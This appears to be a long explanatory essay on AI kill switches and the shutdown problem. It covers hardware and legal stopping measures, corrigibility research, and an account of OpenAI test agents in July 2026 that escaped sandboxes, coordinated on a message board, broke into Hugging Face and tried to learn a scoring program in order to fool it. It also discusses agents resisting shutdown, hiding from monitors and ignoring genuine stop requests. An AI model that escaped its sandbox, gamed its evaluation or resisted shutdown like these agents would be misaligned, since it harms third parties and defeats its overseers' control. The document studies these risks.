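Unit 1 had a backup cooling system that needed no pumps, a pair of condensers in which steam from the reactor could cool and flow back as water. Engineers had designed the condensers' valves to close if their control circuits lost power, because a lost signal might mean a broken pipe. This fail-safe design would have been right in most accidents, but here it shut off the cooling, and for hours the staff thought the condensers might still be working.

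The scram met all five conditions for stopping the chain reaction, but it did not remove the heat that destroyed the reactors. Shutting down an AI agent may leave a similar problem. The agent may already have sent payments, changed passwords, or started ordinary programs that keep running without any AI. Shutting it down doesn't undo any of this, so its operators need a separate plan for finding and reversing these changes that works while the agent's usual tools are switched off.

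### Pulling the plug on an agent

An agent runs in a loop. The model outputs a command, and a controlling program carries it out with a tool and sends the result back to the model. Operators can break this loop by stopping the model, the controlling program or the tools.

In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall asked several researchers about these options in September 2026. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thought a local cut-off was "probably technically trivial", since it may only mean cutting the servers' power or network connection, but that doing this worldwide would be "almost impossible". Defenders can isolate a system with existing security tools, but only if they know where it is running. Vermeer thought local action could be enough for the incidents so far.

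He is right about the cable, but finding the correct one takes some preparation. Data centres have batteries and generators that keep the servers running when the power fails. Companies also use supervising software that restarts any program that stops, often on another machine, so the agent's program may come back a few seconds after an operator kills it. To meet the first condition, the operator has to stop the supervising software as well.

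If the company that made the model also runs it, the company has a better way to stop an agent. The program controlling the agent may be on a customer's laptop anywhere in the world, but it needs a response from the company's servers for each step, so the company can stop the agent by cutting off the customer's account. The agent can't easily prevent this unless it has broken into the servers.

Revoking credentials is more selective. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use a bank account, a code library or a cloud service. By cancelling some of them, a company can cut off an agent's access to payments while its other work continues. But the company has to know about every key the agent holds, including any it has created for itself or found in someone's files. Some services also issue temporary passes and don't check whether they have been cancelled until they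 expire. If a pass lasts an hour, the agent may keep its access for up to an hour after the company cancels it, and that delay has to be included in the total time needed to stop the agent.

Vermeer has also explored "hunter/killer" agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue AI. They might help when nobody knows where the rogue system is. But they would be autonomous agents spreading through other people's computers, so somebody would need a reliable way to stop them too.

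### Chips that need permission to run

Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that manufacturers build the stop into each data-centre chip. The chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Such a keep-alive signal fails safe, because the chips stop if someone cuts the connection or destroys the transmitter.

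A licensed chip works on the same principle over a longer period. It holds a digital licence for a set amount of computing, signed with a key that only the regulator has, and stops when the licence is used up. The owner can install the next licence by hand, so the chip does not need a constant connection.

If a chip needs a signal every minute to keep running, the authorities can stop it within a minute, but it also stops when the signal fails. If the signal fails for one minute in every 10,000, each chip loses about 53 minutes a year, which interrupts any hospital or bank relying on it. A chip with a month's licence would keep running through such failures, but it could also run for up to a month after the authorities decided to stop it. That is far too long to stop a process that doubles every 10 minutes, or even every day. Monthly licences are better suited to slow problems, such as a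 company that trains a forbidden model or smuggles chips abroad.

Either kind of chip would act on the computing power that every AI needs, and would reach agents even if nobody knew where they were. The weak point is that the check runs on the chip it controls, so it isn't independent, and the owner, a hostile government or a capable AI could try to bypass its hardware and software. An attacker who blocked the signal could also shut down every AI system in a country at once.

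Chips already in use will keep working for years, and their owners won't return them for modification. A government that made the signal compulsory tomorrow would therefore control almost none of the world's computing power at first. Nitzberg himself calls an AI kill switch "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

### Reasons not to pull the lever

A working stop doesn't help if its owner won't use it. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned", even when the switch would be trivial to build, because a shutdown costs a company money and lets competitors get ahead.

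Suppose stopping a service for a day would cost a company $50 million. Its staff think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the system is about to cause a disaster, for which the company would pay $1 billion. The company's expected loss from carrying on is $10 million, which is less than the cost of stopping, so it carries on. If the disaster would cost society as a whole $20 billion, the expected loss to society is $200 million, and the company should have stopped. It carried on because it wouldn't pay for most of the damage, even though nobody was careless or badly informed.

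People may also put off a decision to wait for better evidence, but Nitzberg pointed out that they may have to decide before they have all the information. In the calculation above, the staff spent 30 of their 95 minutes deciding. Eran Kahana, a fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of operating a kill switch. He prefers to think of a kill switch as a collection of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and he wants companies to decide in advance when they will use them. What happened at Knight that morning supports his view, since its staff had every reason to stop the losses but no agreed way to do it.

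Exchanges have dealt with this problem better than most. The Chicago pause had little downside, so the exchange could use it on a suspicion, and the traders who might have lost money from it had no say. An AI company could copy this by slowing a suspicious agent for a minute before anyone discusses a full shutdown. It could also give the switch to a safety team whose pay does not depend on sales. A government could take the decision away from the company, which is the idea behind the bills now before Congress.

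### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill to require a kill switch on 23 July 2026, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into another company.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, end users' access to it and shut it down. A company would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model and its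 records, and the department would check that the company had complied.

The bill applies to systems that used more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that sell access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Serious incidents include:

- interfering with a shutdown instruction,
- hiding an ability or action from a monitor,
- causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage that the developer or operator did not intend, and
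- pursuing a goal that they did not intend.

The required abilities are the right ones for a model running on its maker's own servers, and they go well beyond what Knight had. The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version when there is a credible risk of an incident. These measures are easier to use early because they are less disruptive than a full stop.

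The government's part is much too slow to be an emergency stop. It may give an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", and 15 days is 480 times as long as Knight's 45 minutes. In a fast-moving case, the stop would depend on the company using its own switch, under internal procedures like the ones OpenAI rewrote after July. The order would be useful mainly against a company that knew it had a problem and refused to act.

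Whether a company would obey depends partly on the penalty, which is up to $20 million for each day it defies an order. A company whose system brings in $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty would far exceed its daily revenue. A company whose system brings in $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay. The government could still ask a court to intervene, but that also takes time.

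The bill may also fail to cover the July incident that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests in which people deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the incident began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. That would still leave open whether the bill covers unreleased models at all.

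The bill was in committee in September and still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority, where Lieu will hold his party's fourth-highest post.

*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) lists two other proposals, the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September and the AI Emergency Button Act, which the Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced nine days later. The first would have the national standards institute develop standards for controlling agents. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, complained that agents are loose in networks where "nobody can see them or verify who built them". If so, a stop would fail at detection, before anyone could decide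 whether to use it.

### Britain's refusal

British politicians proposed adding a broader power to a bill on cyber security. An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers too. Critics told Kelly that Britain also needed to depend less on foreign technology.

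The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" in September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, quoted the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the US.

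This is a sound objection to relying on a British switch, because its authority would end at the border, as the Chicago exchange's did at the edge of its own market. The objection is weaker against having a switch at all, since Sobel's amendment covered data centres, and stopping a dangerous process in a British data centre would be Vermeer's easy case. The exchange's pause was likewise worth having for the futures, even though it did not save the individual shares.

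In October the government put forward its own amendment. Its stated purpose, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, was to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The optimists recommend learning from incidents, and better inspection could help detect the next one sooner, but neither is the same as being able to stop an incident already under way.

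By 24 November the bill was close to becoming law, and MPs voted that day on a change to one of the Lords' amendments (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026). Its strength was still disputed, and a Lords committee had just warned that it fell short of the security standards the country needed (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026).

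### Copies that nobody can recall

All these laws work best on models that stay on their makers' servers. Lieu mentioned such models when he argued for his bill in August, saying in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without permission. The maker of a closed-weight model keeps its *weights*, the numbers set in training, private.

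Other companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without contacting the company, and can copy the file freely. The company can delete its own copy and take down the download page, but it can't shut down the copies other people hold. If it were legally ordered to stop the model, it could do so only on its own machines.

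Cutting the power still works on a downloaded model if someone knows which building it is in. Revoking credentials still takes away its access to other people's services if the owners of those services notice. Only the chip-based stops could reach copies in unknown places, and only on chips that have them. A large model needs several powerful chips, so it won't run on an ordinary laptop, but small companies and criminal groups can rent or buy those chips.

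The makers of a downloadable model can therefore control it until they publish it, but hardly at all afterwards. Unlike T2's operators, they can see this point of no return in advance. To be sure of stopping a model, they have to decide to do so before they put the file online.

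## What changes when the system can anticipate being stopped?

A nuclear reactor can't anticipate a shutdown or prepare for it. When somebody presses the shutdown button, the result depends on the rods, the water and the fuel. But an AI agent may be able to read its operators' emails and instructions and work out that they might stop it.

An agent that expects to be stopped could change quantities that the earlier equations treated as fixed. It could reduce the operators' control authority by changing a password they need, or lengthen their delay by hiding what it is doing. In the invented example of agents that double in number every 10 minutes, operators who needed 30 minutes to respond had to start while there were fewer than about 1,800 agents. If the agents delayed the response by another 30 minutes by hiding, that limit would fall to about 225.

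Programmers have built some anticipation into software before, as Morris did when he protected his worm against faked signals. But Morris, not the worm, had anticipated those signals, and the worm could do nothing when administrators unplugged their machines.

### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would have a reason to preserve themselves. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general version, called *instrumental convergence*. It holds that some things, such as staying switched on, are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it more simply: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes and criticises Bostrom's thesis.

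Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 8. If it can disable the switch by giving up 1 point, its expected score rises to 9. An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score will disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

A system needs more than a goal to resist being shut down. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program made by DeepMind. MuZero plays to win, but it almost certainly has no information that people can shut it down, and it couldn't prevent them anyway. An agent with access to email and a company's servers might have both the information and the means to resist.

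The philosopher Thorstad thinks the argument proves less than its supporters need. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, so staying on could help with one and conflict with another. A catastrophe would also ruin most goals, so an agent that keeps working on a maths problem after a request to stop might still stop when its actions are about to cause a disaster. Other researchers have proved theorems about how an agent would behave under most possible goals, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that these theorems are little help in predicting what a particular agent will do.

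These are good reasons not to treat resistance as inevitable. But developers train agents to finish tasks, and that goal is enough to give the agent in the example a reason to resist. Whether the agent also gives enough weight to a request to stop depends on its training.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Their definition has four parts. A corrigible agent must:

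1. tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off,
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them,
3. tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault, and
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

This asks for much more than a working switch, because the agent has to help look after the switch.

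An agent can be rewarded for shutting down when its programmers press a button, but Soares and colleagues proved that the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 if it keeps working. If it would score only 4 for shutting down, it does better by keeping the programmers from pressing the button. If it would score 15, it does better by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward of exactly 10 gives it no reason to interfere, and that number changes whenever the score it expects from working changes.

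Programmers could write a formula that keeps adjusting the reward to match. The agent would then be indifferent to the button, but it would have no reason to repair a broken one, so it would fail the third part of the definition.

Penalties for deception have a similar weakness, because an agent that would gain from misleading its programmers has a reason to look for a method the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. A sensible engineer would redesign the toaster instead. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to resist, but they had no design for one and described the problem as "wide-open".

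### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) suggests making the agent uncertain about what people want. In its model, a robot tries to do whatever is best for a human but doesn't know whether an action would be good for her. It can switch itself off, bypass its off switch and act at once, or propose the action and let her decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are worth

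act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switch itself off: 0

let her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Letting the human decide is best for a robot that aims to benefit her, because she blocks the action only when it would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring to her. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

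People make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This equals 2 when *e* is 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better to act without her.

The cut-off depends on how confident the robot is. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is:

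| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a reliable human | Human error rate above which it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40 per cent |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10 per cent |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1 per cent |

A robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a robot that is 99 per cent confident will override people just as readily when it is wrong as when it is right. The researchers warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

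### Where the case for deferring breaks down

Even a small chance of human error can give an AI system reason to act without asking first. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant that is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob should book without asking. People misspeak or deceive themselves about what they want, so an error rate that high is plausible.

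Neth also argues that the game doesn't solve the problem it was designed for, which is the difficulty of writing down people's goals correctly. Whether Rob defers depends on its initial beliefs about those goals, and those beliefs are probably just as hard to get right.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) found that an agent can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if its programmers make errors in describing its possible goals. Soares and colleagues had described such a case, in which programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, so it investigates. But it still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it is certain about the part of its goal that is wrong.

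The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In one example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows which version its code was written for, but the user doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

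| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the user should refuse on an old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on a new one, where it is worth 2. The average result is 1. If the AI instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. So an AI that shares the user's goals exactly may still act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

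The human and the AI could solve this problem by talking if either could tell the other everything it knew. But Garber and colleagues proved that limited communication can make the AI defer to the human less often, and so can giving the human more information. This matters for agents that read thousands of files, because their supervisors will rarely know everything the agents have found.

These models describe agents that calculate the value of each option and choose the one with the highest value. Neth grants that the design of current language models contains no obvious equivalent of this rule. The game is therefore more useful as a design target than as a prediction of what today's agents will do.

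### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley, also a philosopher, defines the *shutdown problem* as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In what follows, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it would reliably choose the first over the second.

A hypothetical agent discovers facts. It may run for a short or a long time, and find between 0 and 5 facts in either case. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the running time is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Thornley proved that, under some ordinary-looking conditions, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. In the remaining 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed.

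Patience makes an agent more useful but also harder to shut down. A useful agent must plan ahead and sometimes accept less now to get more later. Thornley showed that such an agent will also, in some cases, give something up now to affect whether someone presses the shutdown button later, and that the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

Thorstad replies that these theorems describe an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. He argues that a request to shut down likewise gives an agent evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to comply. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident of training an agent to behave this way, because "manipulating the button" is a complicated idea and they can't reliably predict what a trained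 model will do.

Thornley's own solution drops one of the ordinary-looking conditions, that the agent can always either rank two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal. People often can't do either. You might be torn between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still torn between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though you always choose mint with chips over plain mint. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests training agents to lack a preference in this way about when they shut down. The agent would prefer better results among runs of the same length, but choose at random between runs of different lengths. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

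Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the idea on small agents that collect coins on a grid, where stepping on a button delays shutdown. The agents received less reward each time they repeated a run length and couldn't remember their earlier choices, so their best strategy was to choose run lengths at random. On grids they had never seen, they scored about 0.75 for randomness, where 1 is an even split. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports results for four language models that could pay to influence when shutdown came. The training reduced the share of answers in which they did so by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with conventional training, but this is still far from an agent that never interferes.

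Thorstad's main objection is that the agent would give up large gains. Even if delaying shutdown would let it collect a hundred times as many coins, it would still choose the short run half the time. Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness relative to the run length the agent chose, which leaves out this loss, and they acknowledge that the total number of coins is closer to what most people mean by usefulness. Thornley argues that in less predictable settings, such an agent would treat its chance of being shut down as fixed and work normally.

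### Christiano's basin of attraction

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that developers may not need to get corrigibility exactly right. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he writes that an agent will generally build other agents that share its preferences, so if those preferences are slightly wrong, its successors will probably inherit the error or make it worse. A corrigible agent, by contrast, would want its successors to have its overseer's preferences, even where its own are slightly wrong. A roughly corrigible agent would therefore help its developers make it more corrigible. Christiano calls the range of starting points from which this works a "broad basin of attraction".

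This would be negative feedback inside the agent. If each new version helps remove 30 per cent of the remaining error, less than 3 per cent of the original error is left after ten versions. If each version instead makes the error 10 per cent larger, the error grows to about 2.6 times its original size over the same ten versions. The basin is the region where the agent's faults can still be corrected, and its edge is where the agent starts to hide them instead of reporting them. Nobody has measured how wide the basin is.

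Built-in damping worked very well in the EBR-II reactor, where the core expanded as it heated, which slowed the reaction. The metal had to expand when heated, but an agent's willingness to help keep its own behavior in check depends on the same training that produced its faults.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as essentially an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand the problem and fix it. An agent needs to be corrigible so that it doesn't interfere with this work. If the basin is only that, most of the feedback depends on the engineers and is only as fast and reliable as they are. An agent can't report a fault it hasn't noticed, and its developers may not know how to fix one it does report.

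Persuasion is another weak point, because the agent would judge its errors by what its overseers say they want. A very persuasive agent could change their minds by presenting its own view too well, perhaps without aiming to. Everyone would then agree that nothing needed correcting, and the feedback loop would have the same fault as Etchells's resin reactor, whose thermometer wasn't in the liquid.

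### Current models and the reply about instructions

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that current models usually but not always comply with requests to shut down. When models carry on, their stated reason is often that the request looks suspicious or that the task comes first.

A model may resist shutdown because it mishandles conflicting instructions, rather than because it wants to survive. If it is told to finish a task and then told to stop, it has to reconcile the two and may get it wrong. Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to shut down. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which should have increased the resistance if the models were trying to survive.

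The reply is convincing about motive, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on a wish to survive. The agent that disabled its switch to score 9 instead of 8 was only trying to finish its task. Motive matters more for choosing a remedy. Developers can easily rewrite an ambiguous instruction, but clearer wording won't be enough if an agent understands the instruction and still has something to gain by ignoring it.

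### Opponents who already adapt

Engineers have some experience with opponents who respond to their defences. Burglars study alarms, hackers study software, and insects become resistant to pesticides.

A population of insects adapts to a poison without any planning, because the poison kills most of them and the few that survive breed. If one insect in a million can survive one poison, and one in a million can survive another that works differently, only about one in a trillion can survive both, provided the two kinds of resistance are independent. This is why farmers combine or alternate pesticides. Some also slow the spread of resistance by leaving part of a crop untreated, so that ordinary insects survive there and breed with the resistant ones.

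AI developers can create the same problem through training. If they retrain a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the training removes the behaviour the monitor can detect but may leave the behaviour it misses. After enough rounds, the monitor will detect nothing, whether or not the model still misbehaves. Developers can reduce this risk by using several monitors that work in different ways and keeping some out of training.

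Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have designed codes on the assumption that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. By the same standard, a stop for an AI agent should work even if the agent knows how it works. A secret shutdown command hidden in files the agent can read would fail this test. A switch that cuts the power from a separate building could pass it, if the agent has no way to reach the switch or the people who operate it.

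An agent also needs to be able to tell whether a request to stop is genuine. If it obeys any text telling it to stop, an attacker can halt it by planting that text in a document, but if it distrusts such messages, it may ignore a real one. Biyani and colleagues let agents check a digital signature on the request, but some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway.

Developers can also copy an agent, restore it to an earlier state and give it the same opportunity to misbehave thousands of times, which a bank can't do with a burglar. These tests are less useful if the agent can tell them from real work.

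Security engineers and farmers manage adaptive opponents but haven't defeated them. Hackers still break into well-defended companies, and insects have evolved resistance to many pesticides. Defenders cope because most losses are limited and they can try again. Their experience is a good guide to controlling today's agents, whose makers still run the servers. It is much less useful against a system that is better at security than its defenders, if they couldn't recover from a single loss.

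### Scientist AI

To avoid building a system that might resist being stopped, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act to achieve goals. For example, it would use the evidence to estimate the probability that a drug will work. It would have no task that a shutdown could interrupt, so it would have no reason to avoid one. This is a form of inherent safety, which means removing a hazard instead of guarding against it.

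A system that only makes predictions could still acquire something like a goal. If its developers rewarded it when its predictions came true, it might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail, for instance, can cause depositors to withdraw their money. Bengio and colleagues would therefore use a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after the system answers. They would also ask some questions counterfactually, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw the system's prediction.

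The proposed uses of Scientist AI are to speed up scientific research, help build more capable AI safely, and check the actions of ordinary agents. For each action an agent proposed, it could estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance were too high. This could be a valuable safeguard, but the hazard would remain because the agents would still be in use.

The proposal also depends on people leaving the system as it is. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal and having a program carry out the answer. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to do this, because customers pay for software that does the work, not only for software that answers questions.

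## The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this or knew about it for about a week. Investigators have since reconstructed much of the attack hour by hour, so we can apply the four questions to real events.

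The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a practice program in a specified way and bring back hidden text, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It relied instead on isolating each agent in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI meant the agents to have no contact with one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store.

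About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The trouble began during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the software store on 12 May: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, according to OpenAI's August technical report, agents had exploited flaws in shared software to get past their isolation and were also using the internet.

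Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

On 4 July the agents sent the store so much traffic that it stopped working. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator powers over it. OpenAI took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and set up a new store, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

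Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC) and had a new board by that afternoon. On 10 July one of them posted login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Early on 11 July agents extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts or programs belonging to customers of two other companies.

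Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

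By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. An alert at 12:03 on 19 July prompted an investigation, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. OpenAI realised only then that its tests were connected to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

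### An inquiry on OpenAI's terms

At OpenAI's invitation, the research groups METR and Redwood Research carried out a separate inquiry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

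Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI had responded, or what the agents later did to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, though METR says that, apart from the cuts it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Many of the agents' records were so long that the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse them. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers.

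The Chemical Safety Board had more freedom when it investigated the explosion at T2, because it did not need the company's permission to publish its findings. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and to investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers. State officials can demand documents without an invitation. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

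### What fed the growth

Each useful discovery on the board gave other agents a reason to read it and post there too, which is positive feedback. METR found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message. After another three hours, the totals were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. The second three hours added fewer of both than the first, whereas exponential growth would have added more. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

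After one agent showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within the day.

The hardest tasks caused most of the trouble. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved before.

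An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, which is a form of damping. An agent with an impossible task continues until it gives up or uses up its budget, the amount of reasoning OpenAI allows it. These agents rarely gave up, and some had far larger budgets than OpenAI gives its customers. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the flag. METR found that about 60 of 100 agents it looked at, all of which joined the attack at its busiest time, did so mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version did not check how agents found the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident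 and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

Training had also created a slower feedback loop. OpenAI rewarded agents for getting the right result, and some got it by tampering with the computers around them. The reward made them more likely to do this again, and OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one training run. The research model had also been in training while the first message board existed. Wiping that board could not remove what the model had learned in training, and agents built another within three days. Wiping it should still have helped, because cheating in Vaid's experiments spread mostly through what agents could read.

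### Three chances to stop

OpenAI had at least three opportunities to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face:

| Warning | What OpenAI did | Time left before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | The warning did not reach the leaders who later handled the outage | About six weeks |
| 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert | Staff on call let the run continue | 14 days |
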